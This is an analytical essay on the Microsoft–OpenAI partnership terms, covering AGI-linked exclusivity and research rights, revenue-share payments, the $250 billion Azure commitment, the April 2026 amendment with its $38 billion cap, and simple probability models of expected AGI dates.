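Until AGI, Microsoft's licence was exclusive, and only Azure could host OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could still use its own technology and sell ChatGPT, but it presumably could not give Amazon the same licence. Despite this exclusivity, OpenAI could serve US national security customers on any cloud and publish the weights of some models for anyone to download.

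In the BG2 interview, Altman and Nadella both described Azure's exclusivity as covering "stateless" APIs, where the server keeps no information from earlier requests. ChatGPT, however, could run on any cloud. When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that any stateless API calls resulting from it would run on Azure.

Without AGI, the exclusivity would very likely have lasted through 2030, though sources differ and the joint announcement gives no final date. Microsoft told investors on its earnings call of 29 October 2025 that its exclusive rights and Azure's API exclusivity would continue "until AGI or through 2030". PPC Land's *Microsoft Cloud revenue hits $49.1 billion as AI investments accelerate* reports the call in the same way and gives 2032 only for model and product rights. BG2's host, Brad Gerstner, later suggested to Altman that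 OpenAI could not offer its leading models on other big clouds until 2032, unless the panel verified AGI sooner. Altman replied that the stateless API would stay on Azure through 2030. Microsoft's statement to investors is better evidence than an interviewer's summary.

The companies never stated whether Microsoft's post-AGI rights were exclusive, but they almost certainly were not, because exclusivity lasted only until AGI. Microsoft would probably have lost exclusivity at the same time for models OpenAI had built before AGI, since the announcement limits exclusivity by time and does not distinguish between older and newer models. The question no longer mattered after April 2026, when the amendment made the whole licence non-exclusive.

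### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI

The earlier ban on Microsoft's AGI work was due to last until 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* after interviewing Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them.

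The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence. He acknowledged that it would take several years before Microsoft was fully on the path to developing frontier AI itself.

Microsoft still had to keep its models within limits on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI had been declared. The published terms set no such limit on models that Microsoft built entirely on its own. TechRepublic describes the restriction correctly, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO* leaves out the condition about OpenAI's technology and suggests that Microsoft would face the limits if it developed AGI first.

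The companies did not publish the thresholds. They wrote only that these were "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". "Size" could refer to the number of chips or to the total number of calculations in a training run. "Today" meant October 2025, and later models might have reached the thresholds. If a threshold was ten times the computing used for the leading models of the time, and the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, leading models would have reached it in about 20 months (log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years), in the middle of 2027. The companies did not say in the announcement whether the thresholds would have risen over time.

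It is also unclear how much use of OpenAI's technology would have brought a model under the limits. Fine-tuning a GPT model to work in Excel was presumably allowed, because it is not an attempt to develop AGI. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, is less clear. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, from mid-2026, Nadella said that Microsoft had built its own models from the ground up with a "clean lineage", but that some performance gains came from distilling OpenAI's technology at the very end. If such a late step counted as using OpenAI's technology, Microsoft would have had to leave it out of any very large model that it hoped would become AGI.

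OpenAI probably wanted the limits because Microsoft had much more money and could have combined it with OpenAI's methods to reach AGI first. That worry would have disappeared once OpenAI declared AGI itself, which is consistent with the limits applying only before a declaration.

### Rights before and after AGI

In the table below, "after AGI" means after verification, and the end date for exclusivity comes from Microsoft's earnings call.

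| | To the end of 2030, before AGI | To the end of 2030, after AGI | 2031 to 2032, before AGI | 2031 to 2032, after AGI | After 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released models and products | Yes | Yes, with safety guardrails on post-AGI models | Yes | Yes, with safety guardrails on post-AGI models | No published right |
| Research methods and internal models | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Exclusive licence and Azure API exclusivity | Yes | No | No | No | No |
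| Compute limits when using OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear |

Verification would have taken rights away from Microsoft only if it came before the end of 2030. In 2031 or 2032, it would have added the guardrails and removed the compute limits, if the declaration had not already done so. After 2032, it would have taken nothing away, because all of Microsoft's published rights would already have ended.

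### Three possible dates

If the panel had verified AGI in mid-2028, Microsoft would have kept its model and product rights for another four and a half years, including rights to post-AGI models, which it stood to lose under the original AGI clause. It would have lost its research rights and its exclusivity two and a half years early. OpenAI could then have offered its API through Amazon and Google, and Azure would have lost what Nadella called "the real strategic thing" in the partnership.

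By the time of the verdict, Microsoft's engineers would also have spent years learning OpenAI's methods, and they would still remember them after the research rights expired. Technology contracts sometimes include a residuals clause, which lets employees use what they remember but not the documents they were given. Neither company has disclosed whether this contract had one. Without one, OpenAI could have accused Microsoft of using research it no longer had rights to each time Microsoft's own models improved.

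If verification had come in the middle of 2031 instead, Microsoft's research rights and exclusivity would already have expired. Microsoft would have had 18 months of access to post-AGI models, subject to the guardrails, and OpenAI would have been selling the same models through other clouds since January. The end date for exclusivity matters most in this scenario, because verification would have ended exclusivity a year and a half early if Gerstner's 2032 had been right, but would not have affected it if the end date was 2030.

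If the panel had not verified AGI by the end of 2032, Microsoft would never have used its post-AGI rights. Its research rights and exclusivity would have ended in 2030, and its model and product rights in 2032. The licence would not have covered an AGI that OpenAI built in 2033, so Microsoft would have had to negotiate a new licence, buy access as a customer or rely on its own models. It would still have gained as a shareholder if it had kept its stake. But unless the contract let it keep using older models, it would have had to replace OpenAI's technology throughout Copilot by January 2033.

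## The revenue share and the $250 billion Azure purchase

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the revenue share, reported as 20 percent, until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. The published terms of that purchase don't mention AGI, so OpenAI would apparently have had to keep buying even after the panel verified it.

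Microsoft also keeps much more of each dollar of revenue share than of each dollar of Azure sales, because the revenue share costs almost nothing to collect, while Azure services require data centers, chips and electricity. Losing $10 billion of revenue share would therefore reduce Microsoft's profits more than losing $10 billion of Azure sales.

### What verification was worth to OpenAI

At $50 billion of annual revenue, a 20 percent share comes to $10 billion a year. How much OpenAI could save through verification would depend on how early it came and how fast revenue grew afterwards.

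Suppose that OpenAI takes in $50 billion in 2027. If the panel verifies AGI at the end of that year instead of at the end of 2030, OpenAI avoids three years of payments:

saving = 0.2 × (revenue in 2028 + revenue in 2029 + revenue in 2030)

The growth rates below are illustrative, and the amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Annual growth after 2027 | Revenue in 2028 | Revenue in 2029 | Revenue in 2030 | OpenAI's saving |
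|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| 40 percent | 70 | 98 | 137 | 61 |
| 100 percent | 100 | 200 | 400 | 140 |

The savings arrive over three years, so at a discount rate of 10 percent, the $61 billion in the middle row is worth about $50 billion at the end of 2027.

Real AGI would probably raise OpenAI's revenue, so the faster growth rates are more relevant if the panel has good reason to confirm AGI. Even at 40 percent growth, each month the panel deliberated in 2028 would cost OpenAI almost $1.2 billion.

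The calculation assumes that the revenue share would otherwise have lasted through 2030. The October announcement gave no end date other than the verification of AGI, so without AGI the payments might have continued past 2030. The 2030 date comes from the April 2026 amendment, as described by Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company for its customers.

Microsoft had also been paying OpenAI a revenue share, which the amendment ended, according to Directions on Microsoft. The October announcement doesn't specify whether verification would have stopped these payments too. If it had, OpenAI's net saving would have been smaller than the table suggests.

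### Payments "over a longer period of time"

In the joint announcement, OpenAI wrote that revenue share "payments will be made over a longer period of time". The companies did not publish the old payment schedule or the new one, and the phrase has at least two plausible meanings.

OpenAI might have owed the same 20 percent each year but been allowed to pay part of it later, which would have left an unpaid balance when the panel verified AGI. Suppose OpenAI owed $10 billion for each of 2026 and 2027, and could pay each amount in four equal annual instalments, starting in the year it was earned. By the end of 2027 it would have paid $7.5 billion and still owed $12.5 billion. If verification then canceled that balance, OpenAI would save $12.5 billion in addition to its payments on later revenue. If it didn't, OpenAI would still be paying Microsoft in 2030 for sales made before AGI.

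Alternatively, OpenAI might have paid a smaller percentage each year over more years, for roughly the same total. More of the total would then have remained unpaid at any given date, so an early verification could have canceled more of it.

Microsoft's accounts contain weak evidence against a large deferral. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US securities regulators, OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion on 30 June 2026, about a quarter of the revenue Microsoft had recorded from OpenAI that year. If OpenAI had been postponing payments for several years, a large long-term debt would probably have started to build up, but Microsoft's long-term receivables from all its customers rose only from $5.2 billion to $5.5 billion. However, Microsoft might not record deferred payments as receivables until later, and the April amendment could have changed the payment schedule before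 the accounts closed.

### What "incremental" meant

The announcement described the $250 billion purchase as "incremental", meaning it came on top of what OpenAI had already ordered. Microsoft's commercial bookings, which measure newly signed business, rose 112 percent in July to September 2025, before the new agreement. Zacks, a stock research firm, attributes the increase partly to OpenAI's earlier Azure commitments.

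The new order appears in Microsoft's backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received (called "remaining performance obligation" in Microsoft's filings). Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows that the commercial backlog rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion in December. OpenAI accounted for 45 percent of the December figure, or about $281 billion, according to Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary and transcript of the January 2026 earnings call. Subtracting the $250 billion leaves about $31 billion, a plausible amount for older orders that Microsoft had not yet delivered, so Microsoft seems to have added the whole purchase to its backlog at once.

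That suggests OpenAI can't cancel without a substantial penalty, because under US accounting rules companies generally leave services that a customer could cancel without one out of their backlog. The backlog is still partly an estimate, and Microsoft says it considers the "potential renegotiation of commitments" when calculating it.

### When OpenAI has to buy

The companies did not publish a delivery schedule. Analysts at the bank UBS, quoted in *Microsoft’s new OpenAI deal strengthens long-term Azure growth outlook* (2025), thought OpenAI would probably spread the purchase over seven to eight years, at $30 billion to $35 billion a year. Deliveries would then end in 2032 or 2033, around the time Microsoft's model and product rights expire.

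Microsoft's later figures also suggest a long schedule. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said it expected to turn roughly 30 percent of its $678 billion backlog into revenue within 12 months. The rest had grown 112 percent in a year, which works out to an increase of about $250 billion, from $224 billion to $475 billion.

Other customers account for only part of that increase. The backlog excluding OpenAI grew 25 percent, and the entire backlog was $368 billion a year earlier, so other customers added at most $92 billion. Unless their near-term orders shrank, OpenAI must account for roughly $160 billion or more of the increase in services due after June 2027, so it evidently did not place the order mainly to get through a shortage of computing power in 2026.

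### The right of first refusal

Before October 2025, Microsoft had a right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing. If OpenAI wanted to rent servers from another company, Microsoft could supply them itself instead. This could discourage other suppliers from bidding, because planning a large data center is expensive and Microsoft could take any deal that looked attractive.

The October agreement ended this right. About a week later, Amazon announced a $38 billion cloud contract with OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI signs $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon* links the deal to OpenAI's new freedom.

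The Stack's *Conscious decoupling?* presents the $250 billion purchase as what Microsoft got in return for giving up the chance to supply all of OpenAI's future computing. The joint announcement puts both terms in one sentence without calling them an exchange, but they make sense as one, since the purchase gave Microsoft a firm order for some of that computing.

The $250 billion Azure purchase was small compared with OpenAI's plans. Tom's Hardware reports that Altman's goal was to build 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure worth $1.4 trillion. The purchase equals about 18 percent of that sum, although the costs of building and renting data centers are not directly comparable.

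Microsoft could not have supplied everything OpenAI wanted anyway. Zacks reports that demand for Azure exceeded capacity in the quarter before the agreement, costing Microsoft revenue. On the October 2025 earnings call, summarized in Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, Nadella said that Microsoft would be selective about demand that was too concentrated or had poor margins. The right of first refusal was therefore worth less to Microsoft, because it would often have declined to use it.

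A firm order also carried risks for Microsoft, which has to build data centers before it can rent them out. In January 2026, an analyst pointed out that the contracts in Microsoft's backlog lasted only 2.5 years on average, while its computing hardware depreciates over six years. Management replied that most contracts for AI chips covered the chips' whole useful lives, according to Statementdog. The buildings last much longer than the chips, and in July 2026 Microsoft raised its estimate of their useful life from 15 years to 25. Microsoft will therefore need other customers for many of the buildings once OpenAI's order runs out.

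### What Microsoft has earned from OpenAI

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026), about 7 percent of its total revenue. The OpenAI figure includes both the revenue share and OpenAI's purchases. The first four months of the fiscal year came before the new agreement.

The payments have since grown. Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI between July and September 2026, about 11 percent of its revenue, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German report on Microsoft's quarterly filing. The amount OpenAI owed rose to $7.2 billion.

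Microsoft doesn't publish separate figures for the revenue share and Azure. If OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year, the revenue share would have been about $2.5 billion for the quarter. The remaining $7.5 billion would mean OpenAI was buying Azure and other services at a rate of $30 billion a year, the bottom of UBS's range. But OpenAI probably bought some of those services under older orders, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the $250 billion it has used.

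### Whether the commitment has changed

Neither company has announced a change to the purchase. An index.vn article about the April 2026 amendment still mentions the $250 billion and notes that the companies still describe Microsoft as OpenAI's primary cloud partner.

The backlog gives a rough check. In June 2026, OpenAI's part was at least $218 billion:

678 − (1.25 × 368) = 218

This is a minimum because it assumes that none of the $368 billion backlog in June 2025 came from OpenAI. If $50 billion of it did, OpenAI's part in June 2026 was about $281 billion, the same as in December. The figures are therefore consistent with no cut, and OpenAI's part of the backlog should fall anyway as Microsoft delivers the services.

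Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports a total backlog of $677 billion in September 2026, almost unchanged from June. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* reports that the quarter's bookings included another large Azure commitment but doesn't name the customer. A $100 billion cut to OpenAI's order would probably have been visible in the total unless new orders replaced it, but a $10 billion cut could easily have gone unnoticed.

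### The purchase as evidence about AGI dates

OpenAI would want enormous computing power to train AGI and then run it for customers if it expected AGI by 2028, or to serve more ChatGPT subscribers and business customers if that was all it expected. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of placing such an order if it expected AGI before 2030, and an 80 percent chance if it did not. An observer who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing the order, raise the chance that OpenAI expected AGI before 2030 from 50 percent to only about 53 percent (0.9 / 1.7).

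The apparent lack of an AGI condition is also hard to interpret. If OpenAI thought AGI would quickly make computing much cheaper, it might have wanted a condition releasing it from the purchase. It apparently agreed without one, perhaps because it expected AGI to come later or expected to need the servers even more after AGI arrived.

If the Azure order stayed in force after AGI was verified, it would make up for some of Microsoft's lost revenue share. At an assumed profit margin of 25 percent, $250 billion of Azure sales would earn Microsoft about $63 billion. That is close to the $61 billion in revenue share that Microsoft would lose by 2030 if AGI were verified at the end of 2027 and OpenAI's revenue grew 40 percent a year. But Microsoft would have wanted a firm order even if it thought AGI was unlikely, because OpenAI could have moved its business to Amazon or to its own data centers.

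A published delivery schedule would give some evidence of what OpenAI expected. A sharp jump in 2028 might mean it expected a breakthrough around then, while a steady increase would look more like ordinary growth. But the schedule would also depend on how fast Microsoft could build, and in July 2026 Microsoft said demand still exceeded its capacity.

The terms of any cancellation right would be more useful, because they would specify when OpenAI could cancel. A right to cancel if OpenAI's revenue fell short would suggest that the companies were worried about demand, while a right to cancel after AGI was verified would suggest that OpenAI thought AGI could arrive during the delivery period and reduce its need for Azure. The price of the right would be even more useful. If OpenAI had paid $1 billion for a right that would save it $10 billion after AGI, it would presumably have thought there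 was at least a 10 percent chance of being able to use it.

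## The April 2026 amendment that removed the AGI conditions

When Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement on 27 April 2026, they announced the new terms without mentioning AGI. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the amendment would simplify the partnership and bring "greater predictability", and Microsoft posted an identical announcement.

### The old and new terms

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
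|---|---|---|
| Model and product rights | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI or through 2030 | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Revenue share from OpenAI to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI, with no published cap | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Revenue share from Microsoft to OpenAI | Continued | Ended |
| Sale of OpenAI's products | API products only on Azure, other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
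| Research rights | Until verification or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Compute limits when using OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Until AGI is declared | Not mentioned |
| Expert panel | Verifies OpenAI's declaration | Not mentioned |
| Azure purchase | A further $250 billion | Not mentioned |

The amendment ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI for sales of OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft had been paying 20 percent of what it earned from those sales, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, which cites The Information. In 2025, Nadella had described Microsoft's access to the models as royalty-free, but that cannot have been true of the Azure sales while Microsoft was still making these payments.

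OpenAI still has to offer its products on Azure first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrases this as unable or unwilling, but read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is both. If Microsoft could not yet run a new product but wanted to, OpenAI might have to wait for it. The companies did not publish a minimum head start, so launching on Azure one day before Amazon might be enough.

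### Why commentators declared the AGI clause dead

Under the October 2025 agreement, the arrival of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusivity and Microsoft's research rights. The amendment dealt directly with the first two. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which covers AGI on any definition, so declaring AGI can't stop them. The amendment also ended Microsoft's exclusivity, whether or not AGI arrives.

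Willison concluded from this wording that the clause was dead, "as far as I can tell", and noted that The Verge had concluded the same. Foley agrees. Quartz (2026) takes the phrase to mean that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has achieved AGI, although the October terms gave that job to the panel.

The Decoder writes that Microsoft's licence lasts through 2032 however far the technology advances. In the announcement, the phrase about technology progress applies only to the revenue share. But The Decoder is probably right, because the October terms already let Microsoft keep its model and product rights after AGI, and the April announcement repeats the 2032 date without adding a condition.

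This reading is least certain for research rights, because the companies could have left them tied to the panel's verdict. The best evidence that they did not is Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger. If he was speaking precisely, research rights no longer depend on AGI either.

### What the announcement left out

If the companies simply deleted the panel from the contract, Microsoft's research rights would run through 2030, the other end date in the October terms. The compute limits applied until OpenAI declared AGI and had no other published end date, so without declarations they would need a new end date or might last as long as the contract. To apply the safety guardrails, someone would still have to decide which models were post-AGI.

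OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services probably remained in force. On 28 April, the day after the amendment, the research firm PitchBook (2026) still included it among OpenAI's obligations, which it put at roughly $1.25 trillion across seven suppliers.

Microsoft's annual report, filed in July 2026, does not answer these questions. Its note on OpenAI describes the October 2025 agreement without mentioning the amendment, and its exhibit list includes neither contract. US rules generally require a company to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business only in special cases, such as when the company's business substantially depends on the contract. OpenAI depends on this contract far more than Microsoft does, so OpenAI might have to file it when it sells shares to the public. In *An Eye on OpenAI*, a PitchBook analysis, Rolfes (2026) expects OpenAI's prospectus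 to disclose the payment cap but not what happens between the companies after 2030.

Neither company appears to have announced another amendment by early December 2026.

### The $38 billion cap

The companies announced that there was a cap but not how large it was. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) gives the figure, which The Information had from one person with knowledge of the arrangement. The rate stayed at 20 percent, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz. OpenAI would therefore reach the cap after earning $190 billion of revenue that counts towards it:

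38 / 0.2 = 190

The date from which payments count toward the cap is not public. Rolfes's chart of payments under the cap begins in 2025, but Rolfes does not explain whether the contract also starts counting then. The contract may instead count only payments made after the amendment.

The table below compares the two. It assumes that OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025, close to Rolfes's figure, and that OpenAI meets its 2026 target of about $30 billion, with $22 billion of that coming after April. The $50 billion for 2027 and the growth rates come from the earlier example of what verification would save OpenAI. The table also assumes that revenue arrives evenly within each year.

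| Annual growth after 2027 | Cap reached if counting starts in January 2025 | Cap reached if counting starts in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | December 2029 | May 2030 |
| 40 percent | April 2029 | June 2029 |
| 100 percent | December 2028 | February 2029 |

Revenue growth affects the answer more than the start date does. Changing the start date moves the answer by only two to five months, because OpenAI's early revenue was small compared with $190 billion.

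Rolfes estimates that OpenAI will reach the cap around 2028 and save $70 billion to $97 billion through 2030. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives only the higher figure. The estimate subtracts the $38 billion cap from the $108 billion to $135 billion that OpenAI would otherwise pay. At a rate of 20 percent, those payments would require revenue of $540 billion to $675 billion. Rolfes takes these amounts from OpenAI's revenue projections.

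Other revenue figures in the same analysis are much lower. Rolfes also mentions a projection of roughly $62 billion for 2028 and, based on results from early 2026, puts 2030 revenue at $90 billion to $120 billion. Even if OpenAI reached $62 billion in 2027, it would earn only about $167 billion from 2025 through 2028, too little to reach the cap. If it then earned $120 billion in both 2029 and 2030, the cap would save it about $43 billion. The larger savings therefore depend on OpenAI growing about as fast as it hopes to.

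The cap also partly replaces the AGI clause. If AGI sharply increased OpenAI's revenue, OpenAI would reach $190 billion sooner and stop paying Microsoft, without anyone having to define AGI. In this respect the cap resembles the $100 billion profit test of 2023, except that it depends on recorded revenue rather than a forecast. The cap would not help OpenAI if AGI were achieved before the revenue came in.

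### Amazon, customers and a public offering

The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the immediate reason for the negotiation was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud. OpenAI and Amazon had announced in February 2026 that Amazon would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to rent two gigawatts of computing capacity on Amazon's own chips.

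Agents are hard to classify under the October rule, which kept only API products on Azure. An agent is sold as a finished service that keeps track of its work, so it seems like a product that could run on Amazon. But it must repeatedly call one of OpenAI's models, much as a customer's software does through the API, and in February Microsoft and OpenAI had confirmed that stateless API calls would stay on Azure.

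According to Windows Central, Microsoft considered suing OpenAI and Amazon for violating Azure's exclusivity. It never did, and Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the amendment themselves over several weeks. A lawsuit would have been awkward for both companies, because OpenAI was preparing to go public and Microsoft was under investigation in the US, the UK and the EU over its cloud licensing. Wes Miller, an analyst quoted by Foley, thought the amendment would help distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking in its customers.

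Once OpenAI could sell on any cloud, the companies no longer had to agree whether an agent was an API product. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* cites a Financial Times report that Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to end Azure's exclusivity. A company that keeps its data on Amazon's cloud may prefer to buy a model there, even a slightly worse one, rather than set up a second supplier. OpenAI was also losing business customers to Anthropic. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50 percent to 27 percent in about 18 months, while Anthropic's rose from 24 percent to 40 percent. These estimates draw on data from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and Rolfes interpolated the 2026 figures. They also don't show how many customers left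 because of Azure rather than because they preferred Anthropic's models.

Exclusivity was becoming less useful to Microsoft too, because a company that sells a choice of models gains less from being the only cloud to offer one of them. On Microsoft's earnings call two days after the announcement, Nadella said customers would use multiple models, and described generating work in Excel with Anthropic's Opus and checking it with OpenAI's Codex.

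The planned public offering also gave OpenAI a reason to settle the payments. In an early 2026 investor document, OpenAI warned that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. A spokesperson called this a standard legal risk factor. But the October terms would have been unusually hard to explain in a prospectus, because to estimate one of the company's largest costs, investors would have had to guess when a panel might verify AGI. With a cap, they can calculate the most OpenAI will pay. Reuters suggests the cap could strengthen OpenAI's long-term pitch to investors.

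By Rolfes's estimate, OpenAI lost nearly $7 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A 20 percent share of that revenue is about $1.1 billion. OpenAI pays the full percentage until it reaches the cap, so the cap does not help with these losses. It improves the outlook for later years, which account for most of the value that investors in a growing company are paying for.

### Fixed payments in exchange for the AGI condition

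OpenAI gave up the chance that AGI would end its revenue-share payments to Microsoft early, in return for a cap on the payments and an end date of 2030. Microsoft gave up any payments that might have continued after that, but a declaration of AGI could no longer cut the payments short. Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors on the April call that the predictability of the revenue share through 2030 was "a real positive for us".

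Whether OpenAI gained from this exchange depends on when the panel would have verified AGI. The table below uses the same revenue as before, with 40 percent growth after 2027, and counts payments from January 2025 in billions of dollars.

| Verification at the end of | OpenAI's total payments under the October terms | OpenAI's total payments under the April terms | Effect of the amendment on OpenAI |
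|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9 | 38 | Pays 29 more |
| 2027 | 19 | 38 | Pays 19 more |
| 2028 | 33 | 38 | Pays 5 more |
| 2029 | 52 | 38 | Pays 14 less |
| 2030 | 80 | 38 | Pays 42 less |

In this example, OpenAI reaches the cap in April 2029. If the panel would have verified AGI on that day, OpenAI pays the same total under either set of terms. Earlier verification would have made the October terms cheaper for OpenAI, while later verification makes the amendment cheaper.

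But OpenAI did not need to be confident that AGI would come after 2029. Suppose it saw only two possibilities: verification at the end of 2027, which would make the amendment cost it $19 billion, or at the end of 2030, which would make the amendment save it $42 billion. If p is the probability of the earlier date, OpenAI gains on average when

42(1 − p) > 19p, which is the same as p < 42/61.

OpenAI would therefore expect to gain even if it put the chance of verification by the end of 2027 at two in three. Its total payments are capped at $38 billion, which limits its possible loss, while its possible saving grows with its revenue. A company that expected AGI in 2027 might also expect to earn so much afterwards that an extra $19 billion would hardly matter.

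Microsoft receives whatever OpenAI pays, so on these figures it gains on average only if it thinks early verification is more likely than about two in three. If both companies cared only about the average outcome of the revenue share, they would both want the exchange only if Microsoft expected AGI sooner than OpenAI did. That is hard to reconcile with Nadella's scepticism about AGI milestones.

There are simpler explanations. Microsoft may have accepted a lower average payment to avoid the risk of losing the payments altogether and the cost of arguing about AGI. It also received something else in the same negotiation. And because it owned about 25 percent of OpenAI by June 2026, it recovers part of whatever OpenAI saves.

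### Exclusivity in exchange for the end of Microsoft's payments

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the other half of the deal as a direct exchange in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity and no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its Azure sales. Suppose Microsoft sells $10 billion of OpenAI's models a year through Azure and spends half of that on running them. Before the amendment, it would have paid OpenAI $2 billion and kept $3 billion. Now it would keep the full $5 billion, and it could lose 40 percent of those sales to Amazon and Google and still make $3 billion.

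Microsoft might also recover some of the revenue from the lost sales. If OpenAI's sales through Amazon count towards the revenue share, Microsoft receives 20 percent of that revenue until OpenAI reaches the cap, without supplying any servers.

The value of exclusivity to Microsoft also depended on when it expected AGI. At the time of the amendment, Microsoft had four years and eight months left as the only cloud selling OpenAI's API, unless AGI arrived before the end of 2030. It should therefore have demanded more for giving up that right if it thought AGI was a decade away than if it expected AGI in 2027.

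Early AGI would have made the release from exclusivity less valuable to OpenAI. If OpenAI had been sure that AGI would be verified in mid-2027, it could have waited about 14 months and then sold its API on every cloud without giving Microsoft anything in return. Its decision to negotiate in April 2026 suggests that it was not relying on early verification. However, it also had a dispute over Amazon to settle and a public offering to prepare, and even a 14-month wait could have been very expensive.

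Both halves of the exchange would therefore appeal most to Microsoft if it expected AGI early, and to OpenAI if it expected AGI late. But the Amazon dispute gave both companies a reason to sign even if they expected the opposite. OpenAI could have accepted poor terms for giving up its AGI condition in order to get onto Amazon's cloud without a lawsuit. Microsoft could have done the same with its exclusivity because it was no longer sure it could enforce it.

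## What contract terms can reveal about expected dates

Microsoft and OpenAI could have signed both the October 2025 agreement and the April amendment for reasons unrelated to AGI. A small model shows how much an outsider could learn from the October terms about the dates each company had in mind.

### A constant chance each year

Suppose AGI has a constant annual hazard rate, h, which is the rate at which it arrives per year, given that it has not arrived yet. At h = 0.05, the chance of AGI in the next 12 months is always about 5 percent, however long people have already waited. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is

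1 − exp(−ht),

where exp(−ht) is the chance that it doesn't. The average wait is 1/h, or 20 years at h = 0.05 and 5 years at h = 0.20. The lower rate could describe a sceptic, and the higher rate someone who expects AGI fairly soon.

The model measures time from 28 October 2025, the day of the agreement. The end of 2030 is 5.18 years after that date, and the end of 2032, when Microsoft's model and product rights expire, is 7.18 years after it. For simplicity, the model assumes that OpenAI declares AGI and the panel verifies the declaration on the day AGI arrives.

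| | h = 0.05 | h = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | 23 percent | 65 percent |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | 30 percent | 76 percent |
| Expected access to new models under the old contract | 4.6 years | 3.2 years |
| Access to new models under the October agreement | 7.2 years | 7.2 years |
| Microsoft's expected gain | 2.6 years | 4.0 years |
| Part of the gain that comes after AGI | 1.1 years | 3.4 years |

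The model takes the old contract to have ended Microsoft's access to new models at AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. On any day before the end of 2030, Microsoft would still have had access if AGI had not arrived, which has probability exp(−ht). Adding up these probabilities over 5.18 years gives the expected length of access:

(1 − exp(−5.18h)) / h

This is 0.228 / 0.05 = 4.6 years at the sceptic's rate and 0.645 / 0.20 = 3.2 years at the higher rate. The October agreement gives Microsoft 7.18 years in either case, a gain of 2.6 years at the sceptic's rate and 4.0 years at the higher rate.

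To find how much of the gain comes after AGI, subtract the expected time before AGI from the full 7.18 years:

7.18 − (1 − exp(−7.18h)) / h

The result is 1.1 years at h = 0.05 and 3.4 years at h = 0.20. The rest of the gain, 1.5 and 0.6 years respectively, comes from access to ordinary models in 2031 and 2032.

A company that expected AGI soon therefore stood to gain more years from the extension. But how many more depends on what the old contract said. If it gave Microsoft everything OpenAI developed by 2030, with or without AGI, as one unnamed source claimed, the gain is exactly two years at any hazard rate. The rate then affects only how many of those two years come after AGI, about 0.5 at the lower rate and 1.4 at the higher one.

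The constant rate is also a strong assumption. A steady 10 percent a year gives a 51 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2032, but so does a rate of zero until the end of 2029 and 24 percent a year from then on. Microsoft could expect 2.1 post-AGI years in the first case and only 0.9 in the second, where AGI would tend to arrive later.

### One price, two beliefs

If an outsider knew what Microsoft paid for the extension and what each year was worth to it, they could work backwards to h. Suppose that Microsoft gave up other terms worth $34 billion, the most it was willing to pay, and that a year of ordinary models was worth $1 billion to it. These figures are invented. At h = 0.20, the price makes sense if a post-AGI year was worth $10 billion:

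(0.59 × 1) + (3.37 × 10) ≈ 34

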